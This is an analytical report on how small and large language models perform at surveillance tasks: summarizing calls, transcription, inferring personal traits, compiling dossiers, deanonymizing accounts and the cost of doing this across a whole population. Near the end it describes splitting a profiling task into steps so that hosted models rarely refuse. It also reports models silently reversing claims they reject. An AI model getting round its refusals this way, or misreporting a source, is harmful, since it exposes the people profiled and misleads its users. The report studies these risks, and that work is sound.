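
An analyst rarely wants a summary of one short article. In late 2025 Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, replaced its summary test with a harder one of more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens. Models generally hallucinated more on longer articles. Some of the most capable models did surprisingly badly. Gemini 3 Pro hallucinated in 13.6 percent of its summaries, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each did so in more than 10 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a much cheaper hosted model, had the lowest rate at 3.3 percent, and the rate for IBM's open-weight Granite 4 was only a little higher. Vectara told the models not to infer anything, which may have put models that reason at length at a disadvantage.

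Large models may have a bigger advantage in summarizing long documents completely, although training narrows the gap. *MMLDSum-LLM* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained specifically to summarize long documents with pictures. The model scored 0.85 on completeness, against 0.90 for GPT-5 and 0.71 for the next-best hosted models. GPT-5 itself did worse on documents of 64,000 tokens.

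When summarizing several documents, a model also has to work out which points belong together. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) found that mid-sized models matched or beat the largest ones at combining news articles. *From Single to Multi* (Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, 2024) tested five large models on summarizing what up to ten documents said about a given topic. Up to 45 percent of the points in the models' news summaries, and up to 75 percent in their conversation summaries, matched nothing on the list of correct points. Most of the unmatched points were off-topic or too general to be useful, so these figures greatly overstate how much the models invented.

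In another test, which is more worrying for surveillance, Belem and colleagues asked about topics that the documents did not discuss and told the models to answer "No insights found" if so. GPT-4o wrote a summary anyway up to 44 percent of the time, and GPT-3.5 up to 79 percent. An officer who asks what a family's calls reveal about the protests could get an answer even if nobody mentioned them. These are 2024 models, and newer ones probably make the mistake less often.

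Sung and colleagues compared how a small model and large ones summarized phone calls averaging ten minutes, using human translations so that the text was clean. Mistral 7B covered more of the important facts than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o was the most faithful. For one call about a boy at summer school, GPT-4o mentioned only "various sports", while Mistral listed the sports but called the boy Ahmad instead of Ashraf. DeepSeek-R1, by far the largest of the open models tested, was the least faithful, behind a 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate it.

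### From a phone call to English text

The usual measure of transcription is word error rate (WER). It adds up the words that a system replaced (S), left out (D) or added (I), and divides by the number of words in the correct text (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

If a system transcribes "Tell Marta we're meeting Thursday at six" as "Tell Marco we're meeting Thursday six", it has replaced one word and dropped another, so the word error rate (WER) is 2/7, or 29 percent. "Well, tell Marta we're meeting on Thursday at six" also has a WER of 29 percent, although the two added words don't change the meaning. The rate can exceed 100 percent if a system adds enough words.

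Open models are as good as hosted ones on short English recordings. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 speech recognition systems, with data up to March 2026. Cohere's open model had the lowest average word error rate (WER), 5.4 percent, just ahead of a hosted service from Zoom at 5.5 percent. NVIDIA's Parakeet, with only 0.6 billion parameters, had a WER of 6.3 percent and could transcribe an hour of speech in about a second on a data-centre processor. Hosted services did better on long English recordings, with a WER of 7.3 percent against 9.7 percent for open models, and across five other European languages, with 2.7 percent against 3.7 percent.

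Phone calls between relatives are much harder to transcribe, because people interrupt each other, trail off and change the subject. OpenAI's open model Whisper-large-v3 had a WER of 3.7 percent on the leaderboard's Spanish test, which uses read speech. After Sung and colleagues trained the same model further on Spanish phone calls, it still had a WER of 22.9 percent on other, similar calls.

They then translated the transcripts into English with NLLB, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, and summarized the translations with GPT-4o. BLEU, the translation score, measures how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Good translations that use different words score lower, so even an excellent translation usually scores well below 1. The last column compares the coverage of summaries made from human translations with that of summaries made after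 machine transcription and translation.

| Language | WER | BLEU, human transcript | BLEU, machine transcript | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 22.9% | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.40 → 0.28 |
| Mandarin | 34.1% | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.40 → 0.35 |
| Russian | 34.3% | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.37 |
| Arabic | 49.7% | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.28 → 0.17 |

Coverage fell by 13 to 40 percent. Faithfulness hardly changed, staying above 0.91 in every language, because GPT-4o tended to write vaguer summaries when the text was garbled. But the checker behind that score is weak. In a separate test on whole conversations, it rejected only 40 percent of unsupported statements and missed them most often when they swapped the speakers or the tense, though that test set had labelling faults. When measured with FineSurE, a checker that relies on a language model's judgement, faithfulness on the same phone-call summaries fell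 by 12 to 22 points. Models newer than NLLB, which dates from 2022, would probably translate better, but they would still be working from faulty transcripts.

Bambara, which millions of people in Mali speak, is even harder to transcribe. *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (Diallo, Diarra and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 models on an hour of studio audio in which one man reads Mali's constitution. The lowest WER was 46.8 percent. Whisper-large-v3, which had no Bambara in its training data, had a WER of 121 percent. Other versions of Whisper produced Arabic script or a long string of sixes.

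The best systems are more useful than their word error rates suggest. Bambara forms long compound words, and splitting one in two adds word errors even if every letter is right. In one sentence, 86 percent of the words counted as wrong but only 6 percent of the characters. The best character error rate in the test was 13 percent, so a search for a name might often still work. Kuhn and Zimmermann (2026), in *OpenWER*, found that better handling of spelling and compounds could lower measured word error rates by up to 25 points across 52 languages, so comparisons between languages are only approximate.

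Model size did not make up for missing Bambara data. A 114-million-parameter model trained for the language had a word error rate of 48 percent, while Meta's 7-billion-parameter multilingual models had rates of 63 and 75 percent. A Malian agency that wanted to transcribe calls would therefore gain more from collecting and transcribing local recordings than from buying a larger server. It would also need recordings of ordinary conversation, because people in Mali constantly mix Bambara with French, and a studio reading of the constitution contains no such mixing.

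The setup of a speech model can matter as much as the choice of model. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, ran Whisper on their own hardware and measured a word error rate of 10 percent on whispered English. Adding a filter to remove silence before transcription raised the rate to 51 percent, because the filter also discarded quiet speech. When set to English only, Whisper and two hosted services lost the other language in 86 to 99 percent of recordings that switched between two languages.

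### How errors add up

Suppose a name survives transcription 90 percent of the time, translation 95 percent and extraction 90 percent. If the errors are independent, the chance that it survives all three is:

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.77

Out of 1,000 names, the system loses about 230, although no single stage loses more than 100.

Real errors are often correlated, since an unusual name may cause trouble at every stage. If all the losses fall on the same 100 names, 90 percent survive. If no two stages would lose the same name, 75 percent survive. Correlation doesn't change the total very much, but it changes which people are missed. With independent errors, a person whose name comes up in three calls has about a 99 percent chance of getting through at least once. If the system turns that person's name into another one every time, they will be missed however many calls mention them. People with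 names from minority languages would probably be lost most often, or appear in the records as someone else.

Errors at one stage can also make the next stage less accurate. The 90 percent figure for extraction might come from a test on clean text. If extraction finds only 80 percent of names in garbled text, the total falls to 68 percent.

Later stages can also correct some earlier errors. In *Improving Speech Recognition of Named Entities in Classroom Speech with LLM Revision*, Trinh, He and Whitehill (2025) used a language model to correct names and special terms in lecture transcripts, based on how they sounded and what the lecture was about. This removed up to 30 percent of the errors in those words. The same improvement in the example would raise transcription to 93 percent and the total to about 80 percent. In police work, however, a system that corrects unclear names by looking for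 likely matches on a list of suspects risks transcribing the names of suspects who were never mentioned.

### Fluent but false summaries

If the ministry's system misses the voice message, Marta takes her banners to the station and her file stays unchanged. If the summary wrongly has Luis bringing petrol, the police may arrest him even though his friends had told him to stay away. An officer who has only the summary cannot tell the false sentence from the true ones, and the recording doesn't help much if the officer doesn't speak the language. Luis could correct the mistake, but he will probably never see the summary.

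*Don't Scroll Back* (2026) sorts such errors by whether the model got the person, the act or the circumstances wrong, or made up the whole statement. The phone calls that Sung and colleagues studied contain several examples. In one Spanish call, a man named Carlos had driven the speaker to visit relatives and received no help there. In the summary made after machine translation, he wasn't getting much attention. When the call was also transcribed by machine, the summary referred to a "lack of interest shown by Carlos", which blamed him for the neglect he had received from others.

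Models also make up motives. In an Arabic call, a woman said she had stopped swimming lessons for the summer because she swam with "these Muslim sisters". The 14-billion-parameter model wrote that she had stopped "due to religious reasons". A ministry looking for signs of religious observance might well put that in her file. *Towards Automated Error Discovery* (2025) found that dialogue summaries sometimes mentioned distress that the user had not expressed.

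Linking extracted names to other records can attach a mistake to a real person. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026) compared names that a language model had extracted from meetings with names that research assistants had found. The model produced 128 names that the assistants had not found. Of the 92 with both a first and a last name, 22 matched someone in the voter records. The more common problem was a genuine name attached to the wrong speaker. That error is harmless in a study of who attends meetings, but in a search for someone who threatened the mayor, it could implicate the wrong person.

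The difference between Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters suggests that larger models make some of these errors less often. But no model in these tests avoids them entirely, and the rare errors that remain may be harder to catch. An officer will learn to check the source if one summary in six contains a mistake, but will probably stop checking if only one in a hundred does. A system can make checking easier by linking each sentence to the passage behind it, or by copying sentences instead of rewriting them. Pegasus, an older model with 568 million parameters, was consistent 99.9 percent of the time in Xu and colleagues' test because it mostly copied, though it sometimes left out key information.

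Larger models can even be worse than smaller ones at faithfully summarizing documents that make a claim they reject. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, including versions of the same model from different stages of training, on 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair were identical except for one claim, which models would accept in one version and reject in the other. Summaries of the version with the rejected claim were faithful less often, by 7 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 26 for Llama 3.1 70B and 32 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On topics such as health misinformation and social bias, Claude refused nearly half the time, which a reader would notice, but one version of the open model Tulu 3 70B reversed the claim without saying so in 47 percent of its summaries.

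The test documents imitated institutional reports, so the rates may differ for private messages. But people under surveillance also repeat rumours, slurs and conspiracy theories, and an analyst needs to know what they said, whether or not it is true. An 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 that its developers trained without safety data had the smallest gap in the study, at 4 points. An operator with its own hardware can choose a model like that, while a customer of a hosted service can use only the versions the provider offers.

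## Experiments on profiling people and running investigations

Small models seem most likely to be inadequate for profiling people and running investigations. Profiling requires inferring things a person never wrote down, such as where they live or what they earn, and in an investigation someone also has to decide what to look for next. Summaries and translations, by contrast, mostly restate what a text already says. In experiments, models of 7 or 8 billion parameters trail much larger ones at guessing facts from text, usually by 10 to 16 percentage points. There is less evidence on running a whole investigation, and little of it involves small models.

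### Inferring what people did not write

Researchers call this kind of guessing attribute inference. Its best-known test, *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), used 520 randomly chosen Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. The test covered eight facts about each user: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. Two of the researchers read the comments and recorded what they could work out, how certain they were and how hard it was. The researchers then ran nine models on the same comments, and each model produced up to three guesses for each fact, with the best guess first.

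In one of the paper's examples, a commenter complains about waiting for a "hook turn" at a nasty intersection. GPT-4 inferred that the commenter was in Melbourne because hook turns are particularly common there.

GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for the open model Llama 2 70B and 51 percent for Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 did best on sex, at 98 percent, and worst on income, at 62.5 percent. Hiding place names, dates, organizations and other details with a commercial anonymization tool only lowered GPT-4's accuracy on location from 86 percent to about 55 percent. Every model except GPT-4 often ignored the required answer format, so the researchers had GPT-4 tidy up the answers, and the small model's score depended partly on this help.

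The two readers spent 112 hours on the profiles, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20, or 4 cents a profile. The comparison slightly favors GPT-4, because it ran eight jobs at once, while the readers also rated each answer and searched the web for hard cases. Adjusting for these differences would hardly close the hundredfold gap in cost.

The accuracy figures measure agreement with a careful reader, because nobody asked the Reddit users whether the answers were true. They also cover only the 1,066 facts of which a reader was at least fairly certain, about a quarter of the 4,160 possible ones. For many of the rest, the best answer would have been "can't tell". The test does not measure how often a model would have made something up instead, but a ministry that asked for everyone's income would probably get a figure even for people whose writing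 doesn't reveal it.

### How accuracy changes with size

Later studies repeated the test with newer models, mostly on invented texts, because publishing real profiles would expose people. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) used two collections of such texts. One contains 525 short replies that Staab and colleagues generated, each hinting at one fact. The other, SynthPAI, contains comments by 300 invented users. The paper is about defences, but it also reports the models' accuracy on unprotected text.

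| Model | Parameters | Short replies | SynthPAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 33% | not given |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 54% | not given |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 58% | not given |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 57% | 55% |
| GPT-3.5 | undisclosed | 68% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | undisclosed | 68% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 71% | 71% |

Accuracy rises steeply between 1 and 3 billion parameters and then hardly changes up to 8 billion. The better hosted models score 11 to 16 points higher still. Training a small model to reason at length did not help here, since a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output scored only 50 percent on the short replies.

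Large open models can match that lead. *Retrieval-Confused Generation is a Good Defender for Privacy Violation Attack* (2025) also used SynthPAI and found that accuracy rose from 69 percent for Llama 3 8B to 84 percent for Llama 3 70B, and from 68 percent for Mistral 7B to 81 percent for the much larger Mixtral 8x22B. GPT-3.5 scored 70 percent there, 13 points more than in the other study, so the two papers evidently scored answers differently, and results should be compared only within each paper. Still, both found a similar gap, as did Staab and colleagues in 2023. An agency with a server could therefore get most of the extra accuracy without a hosted model, but one with only a laptop could not.

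The newest small models are probably better than those in the table. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) ran ten open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on the short replies, using their own hardware. Qwen3 models beat the older Llama 2 models. Size was a useful guide only within a family. The larger Qwen3 beat the smaller one, but Gemma 4 12B beat Qwen3 14B, and Llama 2 13B did much worse than several smaller models. Gemma 4 12B's lead is somewhat doubtful, because it also judged the free-text answers, including its own. The study included no frontier model, so it does not show whether the gap has narrowed.

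Models can also guess a speaker's traits from audio and a photograph's location from the image. *HearSay Benchmark* (2026) tested 13 audio models on eight traits, including age, health and income, and checked that the answers came from the voice and not just the words. Most of the open models almost never refused, and on average they identified the speaker's gender 93 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio refused every question about weight. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that nearly all models could, to some extent, work out where a photograph was taken. Closed models did best, and all kinds struggled with less distinctive scenes. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) cites GeoLocSFT, a project in which training on a few thousand good captions made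 smaller models highly competitive with larger proprietary ones.

### Guesses based on stereotypes

Many correct guesses rely on what is typical of a group, so the same reasoning gives wrong answers about people who aren't typical. Makhlouf and colleagues illustrate attribute inference with a comment about traffic near an "Industrial Area", the price of karak (a spiced tea) and snacks, and a mall that was crowded before Maghrib, the sunset prayer. They infer that the writer lives in Qatar, is probably Muslim, and is male, the last because it is supposedly men who buy karak and snacks at the roadside. The location is a reasonable guess, but a profile based on these inferences would list a woman who bought the tea as a man, and a non-Muslim who used the prayer to tell the time as a Muslim.

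Frontier models make this kind of mistake too. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six of them on writing that doesn't fit the stereotype of its author's age, and describes cases where models confidently gave the wrong age. In most online text, formal writing does tend to come from older people, so an ordinary benchmark rewards the stereotype. A larger model may simply apply it more consistently. In surveillance, these errors matter most for traits such as religion or political sympathy, where people who are wrongly identified may never find out why the police are interested in them.

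### Agents that compile dossiers

An AI agent is a model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as a web search, and reads the result before choosing the next one. Several research teams have used agents to compile dossiers from public information. Such dossiers are called "open-source", but the term is unrelated to open-weight models.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, tested this on 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. Each search began with only a name and an affiliation, and people checked every fact returned. Without web access, the models got almost nothing right, so the correct facts they found with it did not come from memorized information. The researchers tested models with ordinary search and reasoning features, and ran them inside IcebergExplorer, an agent that repeatedly searches, discards irrelevant pages, updates the profile and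 checks it for gaps.

| Model | Facts per person, ordinary search | Correct | Facts per person, IcebergExplorer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Coder | 7 | 10% | 19 | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 | 4% | 96 | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 92% | 70 | 92% |

Gemini's 4 percent result was due to a failure of the search setup. Only 8 percent of the web addresses it gave led to a working page about the right person, yet the same model was 93 percent accurate inside the agent. Testing only the ordinary product would have badly underestimated what the model could do with better tools.

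The gap between Qwen3 Coder and Gemini inside IcebergExplorer more likely comes from the models themselves. Qwen3 Coder's profiles drew on fewer than two sources per person, while Gemini's drew on nearly 13. Besides being less accurate about what it read, Qwen3 Coder was probably worse at choosing the next step. It may have written worse searches, rejected useful pages or missed gaps that should have prompted another search. Qwen3 Coder is an open-weight family with versions of up to 480 billion parameters, so this result is evidence about open models in general, not about models small enough to run on a laptop.

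Human experts found 15 facts per person, all correct, in about 18 minutes. Qwen3 Coder also found about 15 correct facts, along with four false ones. Gemini found about 89 correct facts and seven false ones in 21 minutes, for less than $3. Whether the extra facts are useful depends on what the operator needs. If the ministry only wants Marta's address and employer, 15 facts may be enough, although Qwen3 Coder's four false ones could send officers to the wrong address.

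Academics are easy to profile because universities publish so much about them. In a second test, 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations checked the dossiers that GPT-4.1 had compiled on them inside IcebergExplorer, and confirmed 92 percent of the facts. For one volunteer, the agent combined dated posts from cafes and restaurants in two cities and inferred a weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth, none of which appeared in any single post.

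### Matching an anonymous account to a person

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried the reverse task of finding the name behind an anonymous account. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had publicly linked their accounts to LinkedIn, and removed the links, names and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then identified 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for most of the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. People who link to their own LinkedIn page aren't hiding, so more careful users would be harder to find. When the agent searched for 33 scientists behind partly redacted interviews, it appeared to identify nine and got two wrong.

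The researchers could not tell how much of this success was due to the agent and how much to the search engine, so they built a second system with fixed stages that they could test separately. They had it match accounts within closed collections of profiles. A language model first extracts clues from each person's posts. The system converts the clues into lists of numbers and finds the profiles with the closest lists. A model then compares the best few candidates, and a final stage estimates confidence so that the operator can ignore weak matches.

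With the confidence threshold set so that 99 percent of matches were correct, search alone found 4.4 percent of the Hacker News users. Adding the comparison by a reasoning model raised this to 45.1 percent. But the full system found only 2.8 percent at the same threshold when linking people's accounts across film discussion groups on Reddit. Comments about films probably contain too few clues for even a more capable model to tell most people apart.

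Most of these tests also assume that the right person is in the collection, but in a police investigation, the writer of an anonymous post may not be among the suspects. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* cites an experiment in which a system had to choose among suspected authors after the researchers had removed the real one. The system tended to pick someone from the real author's demographic group, so a ministry that demanded a name in every case could arrest people because they resembled the author.

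No agent in these experiments had access to a large private archive, such as a seized server or ten years of intercepted calls. An agent might do worse there than on the open web, because it could not rely on a commercial search engine to rank the documents. It might also do better, because the phone numbers attached to intercepted calls already link many of them to a subscriber.

### Splitting an investigation into steps

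A long investigation gives a weak model many chances to go wrong. Suppose an agent chooses well at each step 95 percent of the time, independently of the other steps. The chance that it gets through 20 steps without a bad choice is

0.95²⁰ = 0.36

At 99 percent reliability per step, the chance of getting every step right is 82 percent. A small difference in reliability becomes a large one over a long investigation, though real agents can sometimes detect a mistake and go back. If a programmer fixes most of the sequence in advance and leaves the model only four decisions, even the weaker model gets all four right 81 percent of the time.

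*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests how much dividing the work helps. Its system, AutoProfiler, gives one model up to four roles: planning, fetching posts, extracting personal details and resolving contradictions in the profile. It handles ten posts at a time and keeps a running profile, so the model doesn't have to read someone's whole history at once. The researchers ran it on tweets from the 100 most-followed individual accounts, with names, places and organizations masked, then asked GPT-4 to name each person from the finished profile.

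| Roles in use | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting only | 60% | 72% | 75% |
| Extracting and planning | 61% | 77% | 79% |
| Extracting, planning and fetching | 69% | 84% | 88% |
| Extracting, planning and cleaning up | 70% | 86% | 91% |
| All four | 86% | 92% | 95% |

Llama 3 70B, running on the researchers' own hardware, did better with all four roles than GPT-5 did with extraction alone. Dividing the work cut Llama's gap to GPT-4 from 12 points to six. The planning role on its own added five points for GPT-4 but only one for Llama, which is within the margin of error. This is consistent with the weaker model benefiting more from having its work organized for it than from organizing the work itself.

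The naming test overstates what all the models can do, however, because the targets were celebrities. GPT-4 did the final naming with the help of what it had memorized about them, and no model has memorized facts about Marta. Llama 3 70B is also more than twice the size limit for a small model and ran on four data-centre processors.

AutoProfiler's results on SynthPAI are less encouraging for weaker models. Averaged over eight kinds of personal detail, dividing the work raised GPT-4's accuracy from 78 to 87 percent but Llama's only from 73 to 78 percent, widening the gap between them. SynthPAI's invented users had about 26 short comments each, whereas the Twitter accounts averaged 123 tweets. A likely explanation is that dividing the work helps a weak model handle a lot of text but doesn't make it much better at interpreting subtle clues.

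Weak models also handle some steps much better than others. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) reviews an experiment in which GPT4All, which can run on local hardware, classified public posts for a threat-monitoring system with an F1 of 0.90, not far behind a proprietary model. The same review describes a serious failure to extract names and technical details, which an investigator needs to follow anything up. The models in that experiment are old, and specialised extractors such as GLiNER may do better, but an investigator can clearly use different models for different stages.

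An operator could therefore use small models for most of the reading and a strong model only to compare the last few candidates. Lermen and colleagues describe a version in which a cheaper model picks the likeliest match and a more expensive one checks it. An officer could also do that last check without a frontier model. In the ministry's case, the sender's call history contained two Martas, and a person can compare two files in a few minutes. Manual checking only works while the shortlists are short and few.

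Splitting the work among four roles instead of one more than doubled the input text AutoProfiler used and raised the price per person with GPT-4 from $0.23 to $0.59. On an operator's own computer, the same increase in text would mean a longer wait or more hardware. Mistakes in earlier stages also carry over to later ones, though the clean-up role is meant to catch some of them. When Du and colleagues replaced a tenth of each invented user's comments with other people's, accuracy with GPT-4 fell only slightly, but they did not report the same test for Llama.

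Dividing the work into separate steps also makes a hosted model less likely to refuse. Gemini's own Deep Research feature refused to investigate any of the 30 scientists in Chen and colleagues' study, but Gemini 2.5 Pro refused only 3 percent of the time inside IcebergExplorer. The researchers added an instruction telling the models to refuse tasks that invade privacy, but it blocked almost none of the steps, since extracting facts from a web page looks like ordinary office work. A provider that reviewed all the requests from one account together would be more likely to notice their purpose.

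A fixed sequence also finds only what its designer thought to look for. A system built to list who attends meetings would record Marta, Thursday and the station, but it wouldn't follow up the sentence about Luis. A good detective might ask why the group wants to keep him away. The experiments so far mostly count facts and matched names, so they don't measure how well any model, small or large, identifies questions like that.

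## Calculations of cost and error at the scale of a population

A model that labels one message cheaply and correctly may still be too expensive, or make too many errors, to use on an entire population. Using a cheap model to read every text message in a country of ten million people would cost about $3,000 a day. Watching every camera in the United States would cost tens of billions of dollars a year. In both cases, false alarms may be a bigger problem than the cost of computing.

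### Every camera in the United States

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a widely cited estimate in March 2026, in an essay first titled *I'm glad the Anthropic fight is happening now*. Patel (2026), in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, as the essay is now called, calculates it roughly like this:

1. There are 100 million cameras, and a model looks at one frame from each every 10 seconds. That makes 10 million frames a second.
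2. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the model sees 315 trillion frames a year.
3. Each frame takes up 1,000 tokens, for a total of 315 quadrillion tokens.
4. At $0.10 per million tokens, the bill is $31.5 billion a year.

Patel rounds this to $30 billion. He assumes that a given level of AI ability gets ten times cheaper every year, so the same job would cost $3 billion in 2027 and $300 million in 2028. By 2030, he writes, the job might cost less than remodelling the White House, which would leave political norms as the only barrier.

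The number of cameras is plausible, since ABI Research's *Commercial Video Analytics Market Sizing and Expectations* forecasts 148 million surveillance cameras in North America by 2030. But most of them don't send their footage to the government. Shops alone had 20 percent of US cameras in 2025, according to ABI Research's *Verticalization Is Key to Video Analytics Expansion*, so the government would first have to buy or demand millions of private feeds.

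A person walking at normal speed covers about 14 metres in the 10 seconds between frames, so they could cross a camera's view without appearing in one. One frame a second would catch most people but would raise the bill to $315 billion. The estimate also includes only the tokens a model reads. If the model wrote a 50-token note about each frame, and output tokens cost four times as much as input tokens, the bill would rise by a fifth.

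The price of $0.10 was realistic for a cheap model. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) collected the prices of 318 models in March 2026 and found that the cheapest cost $0.01 per million input tokens, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10.

Hardware tests give a second way to check the total. NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* reports that eight of the company's B200 chips processed 102 product listings a second with Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model with 235 billion parameters that reads images. At that speed, 10 million frames a second would require about 784,000 chips. Patel's $31.5 billion would then come to about $4.60 per chip per hour. That is a believable price, so his total is probably the right order of magnitude for a model of this size. The installation would be enormous. For comparison, the largest known AI data centre has the computing power of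 1.5 million H100s, an older and slower NVIDIA chip, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

A sensible operator would run the larger model only on frames in which a smaller one had detected people. YOLO v11 S, a small model that only detects objects, processed 1,695 images a second on a single B200 in NVIDIA's tests, so about 5,900 chips could check every frame for people. If nine frames in ten showed an empty car park or corridor, the cost of running the larger model would fall by 90 percent, even at current prices.

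Small operators can also afford current prices. Patel's total works out to $315 per camera per year, so a town with 200 cameras would pay $63,000, about the cost of one employee.

### How fast the price falls

The tenfold rule comes from comparing the prices of the cheapest models that reach a fixed benchmark score in different years. The venture capital firm a16z helped popularize the rule in late 2024. When GPT-3 became publicly available in 2021, it was the only model with a score of 42 on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached the same score for $0.06 per million tokens, a thousandfold fall in price, or tenfold a year.

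Epoch AI later found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) covered more models and counted the tokens each needed to finish a test, because newer models often write much more before answering. It found that, among models offering the best performance for their price, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025.

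But prices fell much more slowly for weak models. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the price fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest-scoring group and only 1.7 a year in the lowest. In Du's price survey, the prices of cheap models fell at a similar rate, halving every 1.1 years, or falling by a factor of about 1.9 a year. That trend fits the scattered prices only loosely and doesn't adjust for quality, so it probably understates how fast the price fell for a fixed level of ability.

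An operator that keeps the same model and only buys newer chips would save even less. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar grows 49 percent a year. The table applies these rates to Patel's $31.5 billion over four years.

| Yearly fall in price | Source of the rate | Cost per year by March 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Patel's assumption | $3 million |
| 5 times | Gundlach and colleagues, low end for the best-value models | $50 million |
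| 1.9 times | Du, cheap models | $2.5 billion |
| 1.7 times | Gundlach and colleagues, weakest models | $3.8 billion |
| 1.5 times | Epoch AI, hardware only | $6.4 billion |

Which row applies depends on how good a model the job requires. Patel thinks a model well behind the frontier is "definitely smart enough to note-take a camera feed". If so, the slower rates are more relevant than the tenfold one, because much of the saving has already happened. The claim that cheap models are sufficient is therefore partly in tension with the claim that costs will keep falling tenfold.

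Hosted prices also fall for reasons that don't help an agency already running a small model on its own machines. An index from the data company Silicon Data, which tracks what customers pay per million tokens, dropped 54 percent between late May and October 2026, to under $1. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) attributes such falls partly to customers switching from frontier models to cheaper open ones and partly to price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the cost of renting AI chips rose during 2026 as token prices fell, and concludes that AI companies charge less than their services cost to provide. An agency that wants to hide its surveillance from those companies can't use that discount.

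### Every message in a country of ten million

Text is far cheaper than video. Suppose each of ten million people sends 30 messages a day, and each message takes 100 tokens, including the instructions to the model. The daily cost is:

10,000,000 × 30 × 100 = 30 billion tokens

30 billion tokens × $0.10 per million = $3,000

That is about $1.1 million a year, or 11 cents per person. Even at $5 per million tokens, the lowest price at which Du classifies a model as a flagship, it would be $55 million a year. A government could afford that, so cost alone doesn't force it to use a small model for text, and secrecy is a stronger reason to use one.

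Measured speeds support the estimate. Thirty billion tokens a day is about 347,000 tokens, or 3,470 messages, a second. In NVIDIA's test of its software for running language models, requests were 467 tokens long and answers were 16. One H100 running the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 handled 79 requests, or 38,319 tokens, a second. Four H100s running the 70-billion-parameter version handled 28 requests, or 13,719 tokens, a second.

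| Model | H100s needed, by tokens | H100s needed, by requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 44 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | about 100 | about 500 |

The true number should fall between the two columns, because a 100-token message takes less computation than NVIDIA's test requests but each request has some fixed overhead. For the small model, that means two to six servers with eight chips each. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per H100, the daily bill is between $720 and $3,170, close to the estimate from token prices. The larger model needs about eleven times as much hardware for the same work.

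Newer chips are faster. A server with eight B300s produced 171,114 tokens a second with Llama 3.1 8B in a news summarization test. Two such servers would fall just short of 347,000 tokens a second, and labeling a text is easier than summarizing it.

The weakest assumption is that each message and its instructions take 100 tokens in total. A short message might use 20, leaving 80 for the instructions. A ministry that attached a 2,000-token definition of extremism to every message would add $60,000 a day at the same price. It could avoid most of this cost by processing the definition once and reusing the result. Putting many messages in one request would also save tokens, but at the risk of the unusable output that Hilbig got on some complex tasks.

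NVIDIA's Parakeet can transcribe about an hour of audio per second on one data-centre chip. At that speed, 20 more chips could transcribe ten minutes of talk a day from each of the ten million people, though the transcripts would contain errors.

### Costs outside the computing bill

None of these figures includes the cost of getting the data. Phone companies can hand over ordinary text messages, but end-to-end encrypted apps such as Signal scramble messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. To read those, an agency has to break into phones, seize them or recruit someone in the conversation. Each method costs far more per person than 11 cents a year, and a language model of any size doesn't remove that cost.

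Storage is a serious expense for video but not for text. At 1,000 bytes each, the 300 million daily messages would take up 300 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. If each camera frame takes 100,000 bytes, Patel's cameras would send a terabyte every second and would need about half an hour to reach the 2 petabytes that the NSA held in its system in 2011. An agency could save only the model's notes and delete the pictures, but then nobody could check whether the notes were right.

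Wages are another cost. Engineers have to connect the databases and keep the system running, and someone has to review what it flags. The number of flags depends on the error rate.

### Three thousand messages in 300 million

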